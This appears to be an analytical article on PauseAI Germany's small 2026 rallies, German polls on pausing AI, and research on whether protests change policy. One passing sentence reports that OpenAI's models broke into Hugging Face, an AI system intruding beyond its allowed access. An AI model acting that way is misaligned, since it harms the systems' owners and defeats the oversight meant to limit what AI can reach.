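Berlin's November turnout was ordinary for a city of its size. Berlin has about 3.8 million inhabitants, so 90 protesters is about 24 per million. London has about nine million, so the 300 who marched there in February is about 33 per million. If only half of the London marchers came for PauseAI, the London figure falls to about 17 per million, below Berlin's. London also has advantages that Berlin lacks. Miller points to Google DeepMind's headquarters, large OpenAI and Anthropic offices, and hundreds of AI safety researchers, people who are unusually likely to have heard of the problem.

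Berlin's turnout looks smaller when the date is taken into account. By November the public had heard about the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, none of which the February marchers had heard about. Berlin should therefore be compared with the London rally on 21 November. If 1,000 people attended that rally, turnout was about 111 per million inhabitants, more than four times Berlin's rate. If 600 attended, it was still nearly three times Berlin's rate.

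London's branch has been protesting for longer. A PauseAI protest there drew a few dozen people in the summer of 2025, and one the following February drew 300. London therefore passed 90 between those dates, which puts Berlin roughly eight to sixteen months behind. The German branch has learned from the British one. Miller recalls that PauseAI Germany left a training conference in London in June 2025 "with renewed purpose" and then organised the professors' appeal.

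The September rally's turnout of 30 was not small for a working day. Reporters found slightly fewer people at protests on two weekdays in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The November rally drew about 90 people, a large turnout for PauseAI Germany, which had only about a hundred members in January and apparently had no help from a union or a climate group.

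## Why do so few people march, and can small protests change policy?

About one in every 930,000 people in Germany came to PauseAI Germany's November rally at the Brandenburg Gate. Nine days later, the digital industry association Bitkom published a survey in which 49 per cent of respondents feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. That would be about 35 million people aged 16 and over. If Berliners worry as much as other Germans, about 1.6 million of them share this fear. Even if every participant lived in Berlin, only about one in 18,000 of them attended the rally.

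### What Germans tell pollsters

Bitkom surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 and over. The most popular idea was an off switch for all AI systems, which 92 per cent supported, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026), 85 per cent wanted stricter rules for especially capable AI, and 80 per cent saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity. Yet 56 per cent thought AI was more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity.

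Bitkom represents technology companies, so it had little reason to exaggerate the fear. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, blamed the loss of trust on both "theoretical alarmism" and the many security incidents, according to manage it's *Not-Aus für KI*. He said the result should prompt more attention to safety, and he praised the government for its AI safety institute, AISI Deutschland.

Only one recent German poll seems to have asked directly about a pause. YouGov questioned 2,161 eligible voters from 11 to 14 September for a briefing service of the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The Protestant news agency epd reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) that 64 per cent supported temporarily stopping development of especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubt that people can adequately control the risks. Twenty per cent opposed this and 17 per cent did not know.

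Support ranged from 72 per cent among Green voters to 61 per cent among AfD voters, with SPD voters at 70, Left voters at 67 and Christian Democrats at 63. The 11-point spread is small, so a pause was not yet a partisan question in Germany.

The wording probably raised support. A respondent could agree to stop "if experts have great doubts" without deciding whether experts have such doubts now. YouGov also asked about a temporary stop, whereas PauseAI Germany's version has no end date, and the question as epd reports it included no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The timing may also have raised support, since Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay appeared on the second day of the survey. The 64 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that Germans accept the principle than that they want PauseAI Germany's treaty.

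| Pollster and date | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, June 2026 | Is AI more of an opportunity or a danger? | 69% opportunity, 27% danger |
| YouGov, September 2026 | A temporary stop for especially powerful AI if experts have great doubts about control | 64% for, 20% against |
| Bitkom, November 2026 | An off switch for all AI systems | 92% for |
| Bitkom, November 2026 | Stricter rules for especially capable AI | 85% for |
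| Bitkom, November 2026 | Could an AI acting on its own wipe out humanity? | 49% fear so |
| Bitkom, November 2026 | Is AI more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity? | 56% opportunity |

Support falls as the measure becomes more demanding. Almost everybody wants an off switch, but a company can build one and keep training larger models, as OpenAI did after its September stop. *Umfrage*, a dpa report from October, found that almost 90 per cent of respondents called worldwide rules for the use of AI, another undemanding idea, important or very important. The government could cite these figures in support of its policy of testing and supervision.

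Wording also complicates comparisons over time. In June, Bitkom (2026) found that 69 per cent saw AI as more of an opportunity, 13 points more than in November. If the June sample was about as large, chance would rarely produce such a gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys, which may have changed people's minds. But the November question was about humanity and the June one apparently was not, and somebody who finds AI useful at work may still worry about its effect on humanity. Bitkom would have to repeat one of the questions word for word to separate a change in opinion from the effect of the wording.

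### Why agreement rarely becomes attendance

The best description of how sympathisers fail to turn up comes from a much larger protest. In October 1983, about half a million people demonstrated in The Hague against new nuclear missiles. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a Dutch community before and after it, and published the results in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987). About three-quarters of the residents sympathised with the cause. Campaigners reached about three-quarters of these sympathisers, a sixth of the people they reached wanted to go, and a third of those who wanted to go actually went:

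¾ × ¾ × ⅙ × ⅓ ≈ 3 per cent

About 97 per cent of this community did not attend one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history, despite the months of preparation behind it.

In that community, about one in 18 of the sympathisers whom campaigners reached took part. At the same rate, a crowd of 90 would mean that PauseAI Germany had reached about 1,600 sympathisers, which is believable for a group with around a hundred members and no large partner organisation. This estimate is rough, because members go to their own rallies far more often than strangers do. But it suggests that much of the gap exists because hardly any of the millions of worried Germans knew about the rally.

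People who did know had a reason to leave it to others. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If protesters win a treaty that prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home. Each participant pays the train fare and gives up a Sunday afternoon, but one person's presence makes almost no difference to the result. So few people may march even when many want the treaty. Schmidt told the Walsroder Zeitung that he too had once left the danger to others.

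Olson's argument should apply less to a small rally. One more person at Pariser Platz would have made the crowd of 90 more than one per cent bigger, while one more at a demonstration of 100,000 adds a thousandth of a per cent. But someone who thinks a rally of 90 will achieve nothing won't be tempted to join just because they would make it slightly bigger.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people are more likely to protest when they expect a larger crowd. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues (2019) told students in Hong Kong how many of their peers planned to join a democracy march. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go. Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel and colleagues (2022) ran similar experiments in Germany in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*. A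 higher turnout estimate made supporters of a right-leaning movement less willing to protest and supporters of a left-leaning one more willing. The researchers thought the left-leaning supporters cared more about being with other protesters. PauseAI Germany needs to win over voters of every party, so it can't assume that advertising its growth will bring more of them to its protests.

### A distant danger and nearer ones

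The risk is also hard to protest against because superintelligence has not harmed anyone yet. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people worried more about present harms. The thousands who protested against the AfD at the Brandenburg Gate in September knew what had happened, who had done it and which parties to support instead. PauseAI Germany asks people to protest against companies based mostly in California over a possible future harm, and to demand a treaty that Germany cannot conclude alone.

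Someone can sincerely fear extinction and still rank it far below other concerns. Before the federal election of February 2025, voters mostly named immigration and the economy as Germany's main problems, and AI played little part in the campaign. AI has surely become a bigger concern since then, but worry does not make people willing to make sacrifices. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a survey report co-published by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, found that Germans felt more threatened by cyberattacks and AI-based fraud than by violent crime or natural disasters. They wanted politicians and companies to act decisively, but few would give up other public services for more security or spend their own money on precautions.

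Many Germans may also dismiss the warnings as marketing. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, argued that large parts of the German public mistake talk of superintelligence for Silicon Valley advertising, which he thinks helps the people who want to develop AI faster. Bitkom's 49 per cent suggests that about half the public has not dismissed the danger completely. But if Fersen is right about much of the other half, AI executives' warnings in September could have put some people off a protest that repeated them.

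The age of those who worry about AI also matters. In Bitkom's survey, 61 per cent of people aged 65 or over feared extinction, compared with 34 per cent of those aged 16 to 29. In YouGov's poll, support for a pause also tended to rise with age. School pupils and students filled Germany's largest recent climate protests, but their age group is the least afraid of AI. Older Germans may find it harder to travel to Berlin and stand in a square in November, but they vote, and around two-fifths of the electorate is 60 or older. A letter-writing campaign might therefore suit PauseAI Germany's likely supporters better than a march.

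Habit and resignation may keep younger people away. Most Germans use AI but do not trust it, according to Ipsos (2026). In a preprint about young people, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2025) call one possible response "KI-Resignation". They describe how daily contact with AI shapes young people's relationships, self-image and expectations of the future. A person who cannot imagine life without a technology may dislike where it is heading but see no point in objecting. PauseAI's leaders also regard this fatalism as an obstacle, because nobody will stop the AI race if everyone believes it cannot be stopped.

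In September, the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger asked "Where's the 'AI' Greta?", according to a notice in the University of Lucerne's *Tages-Anzeiger* (2026). Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Thirteen months later, by the organisers' count, 1.4 million people joined climate protests in Germany on a single day. Her example shows that a protest much smaller than Berlin's can grow very large. But people remember Thunberg because such growth is so unusual, and climate campaigners had spent decades preparing the public for her message.

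### What larger protests have achieved

The effect of protests is hard to measure because a conservative town will draw a larger conservative rally and also elect more conservatives, even if the rally changes nobody's mind. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to isolate the effect of the rally itself.

On 15 April 2009, several hundred thousand Americans in more than 500 places attended rallies of the Tea Party, a movement against taxes and government spending. Rain keeps some protesters at home but does not itself change a town's politics, so Madestam and colleagues compared rainy and dry counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day. Because rain made some rallies smaller by chance, later differences between the two groups of counties were probably effects of the rallies.

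In counties where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards and more people shared its views. Republicans also won more votes there in the 2010 congressional elections, and each extra protester added well over one vote. Members of Congress voted more conservatively if their districts had held large rallies. The rallies therefore did more than reveal opinions that people already held.

PauseAI Germany cannot expect the same effect from 90 people. Even if each participant in Berlin changed ten votes, that would be only 900 out of nearly 50 million in the 2025 federal election. The Tea Party also had sympathetic television coverage, wealthy backers and a major party that wanted its supporters' votes.

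*The Power of Youth*, by Marc Fabel, Matthias Flückiger and colleagues, examines the 2019 climate strikes in Germany. The researchers collected information on nearly 4,000 protests by Fridays for Future, the movement that Thunberg inspired, and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people travelled to them from each district. Where more people took part, the Greens later won more votes. Many of the protesters were too young to vote, but the researchers found signs that they had influenced their parents. Green politicians also posted more about the climate, and local newspapers wrote more about it.

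Participation in protests isn't randomised in the phone data, so this design is somewhat weaker than one based on rain, though Fabel and colleagues used several methods to rule out other explanations. António Valentim's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes* also studied Fridays for Future and found that the effect on German voters depended on seeing protests repeatedly. If the same holds for AI, the two rallies in seven weeks would need to be followed by more to influence voters.

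No party in the Bundestag has adopted the demand for a pause, so its supporters cannot vote for it the way voters worried about the climate could vote for the Greens. Support for a pause is spread fairly evenly across the parties, which makes it easier for PauseAI Germany to stay non-partisan but also means that no party would obviously gain by taking up the issue.

Politicians may react to a protest before any election. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this for *Demonstrating Power* (2017) by showing elected Belgian politicians television news reports about a demonstration, altered so that the protesters seemed more or less numerous, united, respectable and committed. The politicians paid more attention to the issue, and moved closer to the protesters' position, mainly when the crowd was large and agreed on what it wanted. A rally of 90 people with one demand is small, but more united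 than the larger coalitions in London and San Francisco.

All of these studies concern politics in general or large movements. No study appears to have measured whether an AI protest changed votes, opinions or legislation. Researchers tend to choose protests that became famous, so the published results probably overstate how effective protest usually is.

### The 3.5 per cent figure

Campaigners often cite a 3.5 per cent threshold from the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part at its peak. In Germany that would be about 2.9 million people, 32,000 times the number at the November rally.

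The campaigns tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. A dictator falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying, and a crowd of millions can persuade them to stop. But even if the German government gave PauseAI Germany everything it asked for, there would be no pause unless the United States and China also agreed.

The 3.5 per cent figure also comes from a pattern in past campaigns, which does not show that reaching that size causes success. Very few campaigns have been that large, and those that were had probably won over much of the country already. In a 2020 review of the rule, Chenoweth named two movements that failed despite passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Many other campaigns succeeded with far fewer people, so a German group would not necessarily need to reach 3.5 per cent.

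Germany's own protests against nuclear missiles are a better comparison, because they also concerned a technology that only the superpowers could agree to limit. On 22 October 1983, by the organisers' count, about 1.3 million people demonstrated across West Germany, roughly 2 per cent of its population. A month later the Bundestag approved the missiles anyway. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap that entire class of weapons. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power certainly mattered more than anything that happened in Bonn. The protests at least show that a movement can lose the vote in parliament and still see much of its demand met four years later.

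### Moderate and disruptive tactics

A small group can get more attention by blocking a road than by holding placards, but it may lose supporters. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) called this "the activist's dilemma". In their experiments, people read about protesters who used either moderate methods or extreme ones, such as blocking traffic or damaging property. Extreme methods reduced support for the movement, even among people who had been sympathetic, mainly because readers found it harder to identify with the protesters.

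The effect on a moderate group can be different when another group does the blocking. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described two factions of the same movement to 2,772 people. When one faction used radical tactics, people thought better of the moderate one because it looked more reasonable by contrast. A faction with radical aims but calm behaviour did not have this effect.

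A real protest produced a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation uninvolved in the disruption, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that week could have contributed to the rise.

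PauseAI has chosen the moderate role. It rules out violence and says it will not ally with groups it expects to be violent. The experiments support that choice, and they imply that more disruptive AI protesters might help PauseAI, as long as the public can tell the groups apart. That may be hard because the movement is young and its groups have similar names.

### PauseAI's case for building a movement

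In early summer 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleague Matilda da Rui argued for a mass movement, with contributions from Schmidt. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes most of it and does nothing, because her voters never write to her about it. They say they encountered this problem at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

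In their view, a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, and a finished technical plan. It also needs an organisation that can act quickly when an event suddenly draws attention. PauseAI wants to supply the mandate, the political will and the quick reaction, and leaves most of the technical drafting to organisations such as MIRI and ControlAI.

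Fournes and da Rui see protests mainly as a way of showing politicians that worried voters exist. They compare politicians to people choosing a restaurant for a date, who pick a crowded one over an empty one they have heard is wonderful because nobody will blame them if the crowded one disappoints. In the same way, they argue, a visible movement makes it less risky for politicians who privately worry about AI to act on that worry.

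PauseAI grows through organisers who train other organisers. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people hand out flyers and run a first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with the other groups. The national branch tries to make sure each group would survive if its leader moved away. Fournes and da Rui cite research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those with friends taking part were more likely to go through with it.

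Their theory depends heavily on events, and Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power supports it. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a moratorium on her plan to keep German reactors running longer, and that summer the Bundestag voted to close them all by 2022. Campaigners had opposed nuclear power for more than 30 years, so politicians knew what the public would accept. The comparison is limited because Merz cannot switch off an American data centre the way Merkel could switch off German reactors.

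September 2026 was an early test of the theory for PauseAI Germany. PauseAI UK reported tens of thousands of sign-ups after the industry's warnings, but only about 30 people came to protest in Berlin. Fournes and da Rui could reasonably answer that an organisation has to exist before such an event, and that the German one was still too small. That answer would be less convincing if turnout were similar after another such event.

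### What the movement has to show for its money

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and by early summer it had groups in more than 15 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. In a campaign before the AI summit in India, twelve national groups got supporters to send thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. PauseAI France had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

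Most of these achievements are activities, and Fournes and da Rui listed them in an appeal for donations. The closest to a political result came from the Brussels conference, which eight members of the European Parliament attended. Fournes and da Rui say it led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, to suggest conditional limits on AI development above certain capability thresholds. He proposed adding them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These limits are close to what PauseAI wants, but they were only a suggestion, and companies sign the code voluntarily.

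The network had enough money to last until October and needed 300,000 dollars a year just to survive. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. It is unclear how much the network has raised since, but the rallies in November suggest it has kept going.

### Objections to the strategy

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think a mass movement could backfire. One reader responding to Fournes and da Rui passed on the worry that inexperienced campaigners would create a lot of political will and then lose control of it to more skilful politicians or companies. The reader's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to protect the public from the railways and which, on one reading of its history, ended up protecting the railways from competition.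 AI companies could similarly set up a sham safety body that bans their rivals' research but not their own.

PauseAI tries to protect its demand partly through its structure. Its branches use the name under a licence that the international organisation can withdraw, and they may not contradict its core positions. It also wants the demand to be specific enough that supporters would notice if somebody changed it. A volunteer from PauseAI Australia gave an example of this vigilance. When he proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI at a meeting of national branches, a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies might exploit them as they had exploited green labels.

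These rules can protect PauseAI's name better than its demand. If a government passed a weak law and called it a pause, PauseAI could object, but it would need the public to listen. Another reader gave a stronger reply to the capture argument, saying that it counts against any attempt to regulate AI, so it is a reason to draft regulations carefully but hardly a reason to do nothing. The person who had relayed the worry agreed that it did not outweigh the case for campaigning.

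A related fear is that the movement will turn against AI in general. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join his branch care much less about extinction than about other grievances, and said that volunteers keep bringing the conversation back to extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) rejected the idea that involving the public is very dangerous. Grace, who led the large 2024 survey of AI researchers, also thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her conclusion follows if the danger from AI is as large as she believes, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is small.

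PauseAI's name also causes difficulties. Critics told Fournes and da Rui that the public will judge PauseAI and PauseAI US together, and wanted a fuller account of the two organisations' shared history, which PauseAI promised to write. German voters are unlikely to know about this dispute, but a journalist who looks up PauseAI Germany could easily find it.

The most serious objection may be that the protests are growing too slowly. In his review of PauseAI UK's first year, Miller imagined protests continuing to double every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. A reader calculated that, starting from 300 people in February 2026, reaching a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, until the end of 2032. The reader compared this with a forecast that AI would surpass top human experts by February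 2029, when London's protests would draw about 11,000 people at Miller's rate. The protests could grow faster after a shock, as the September sign-ups suggest, but steady growth at the present rate would probably come too late on PauseAI's own view of the danger.

A pause may also be possible without a mass movement. Fournes and da Rui concede that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without one. They argue that AI is different because companies and states have so much more to gain by continuing. This seems right, since nobody expected human cloning to create a trillion-dollar company.

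### What a group of 90 can do

Small protests can get into the newspapers, particularly when reporters already need a picture for a story. The September rally led to a long profile of Schmidt in a local paper in Lower Saxony. The November rally was larger but seems to have received much less independent coverage. This is probably because people across the country were discussing Amodei's essay in September, while journalists had a government summit to cover in November.

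According to Fournes and da Rui, several large newspapers, including the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, used pictures of PauseAI's placards to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. A photograph of 90 people in front of the Brandenburg Gate can serve the same purpose. It shows readers that some Germans want a pause, but doesn't persuade them that many do.

Contacting legislators takes even fewer people. In a Michigan experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents supporting a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Members of the Bundestag usually vote with their party, so a few calls would change fewer votes in Berlin. They might still affect what a member raises inside the party, especially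 if that member sits on the digital committee.

By early summer, PauseAI Germany had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6 per cent of the total. That figure also comes from the organisation itself, but it is more informative than the later count of offices contacted. The group's weakness is its limited geographic reach, because members of parliament care most about their own voters and 15 local groups cannot cover many of Germany's 299 constituencies. Five people in the right constituency could do more to influence a member than another 50 at the Brandenburg Gate.

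A rally can also turn sympathisers into regular participants if they come with people they know. Leonardo Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues paid randomly chosen students in Hong Kong to attend a democracy march and help estimate the size of the crowd (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2021). The following year, these students were more likely to march again without payment, but only if many of their classmates had also received the offer. This favours recruiting through PauseAI Germany's local groups, whose members can travel to Berlin together and meet again the following week.
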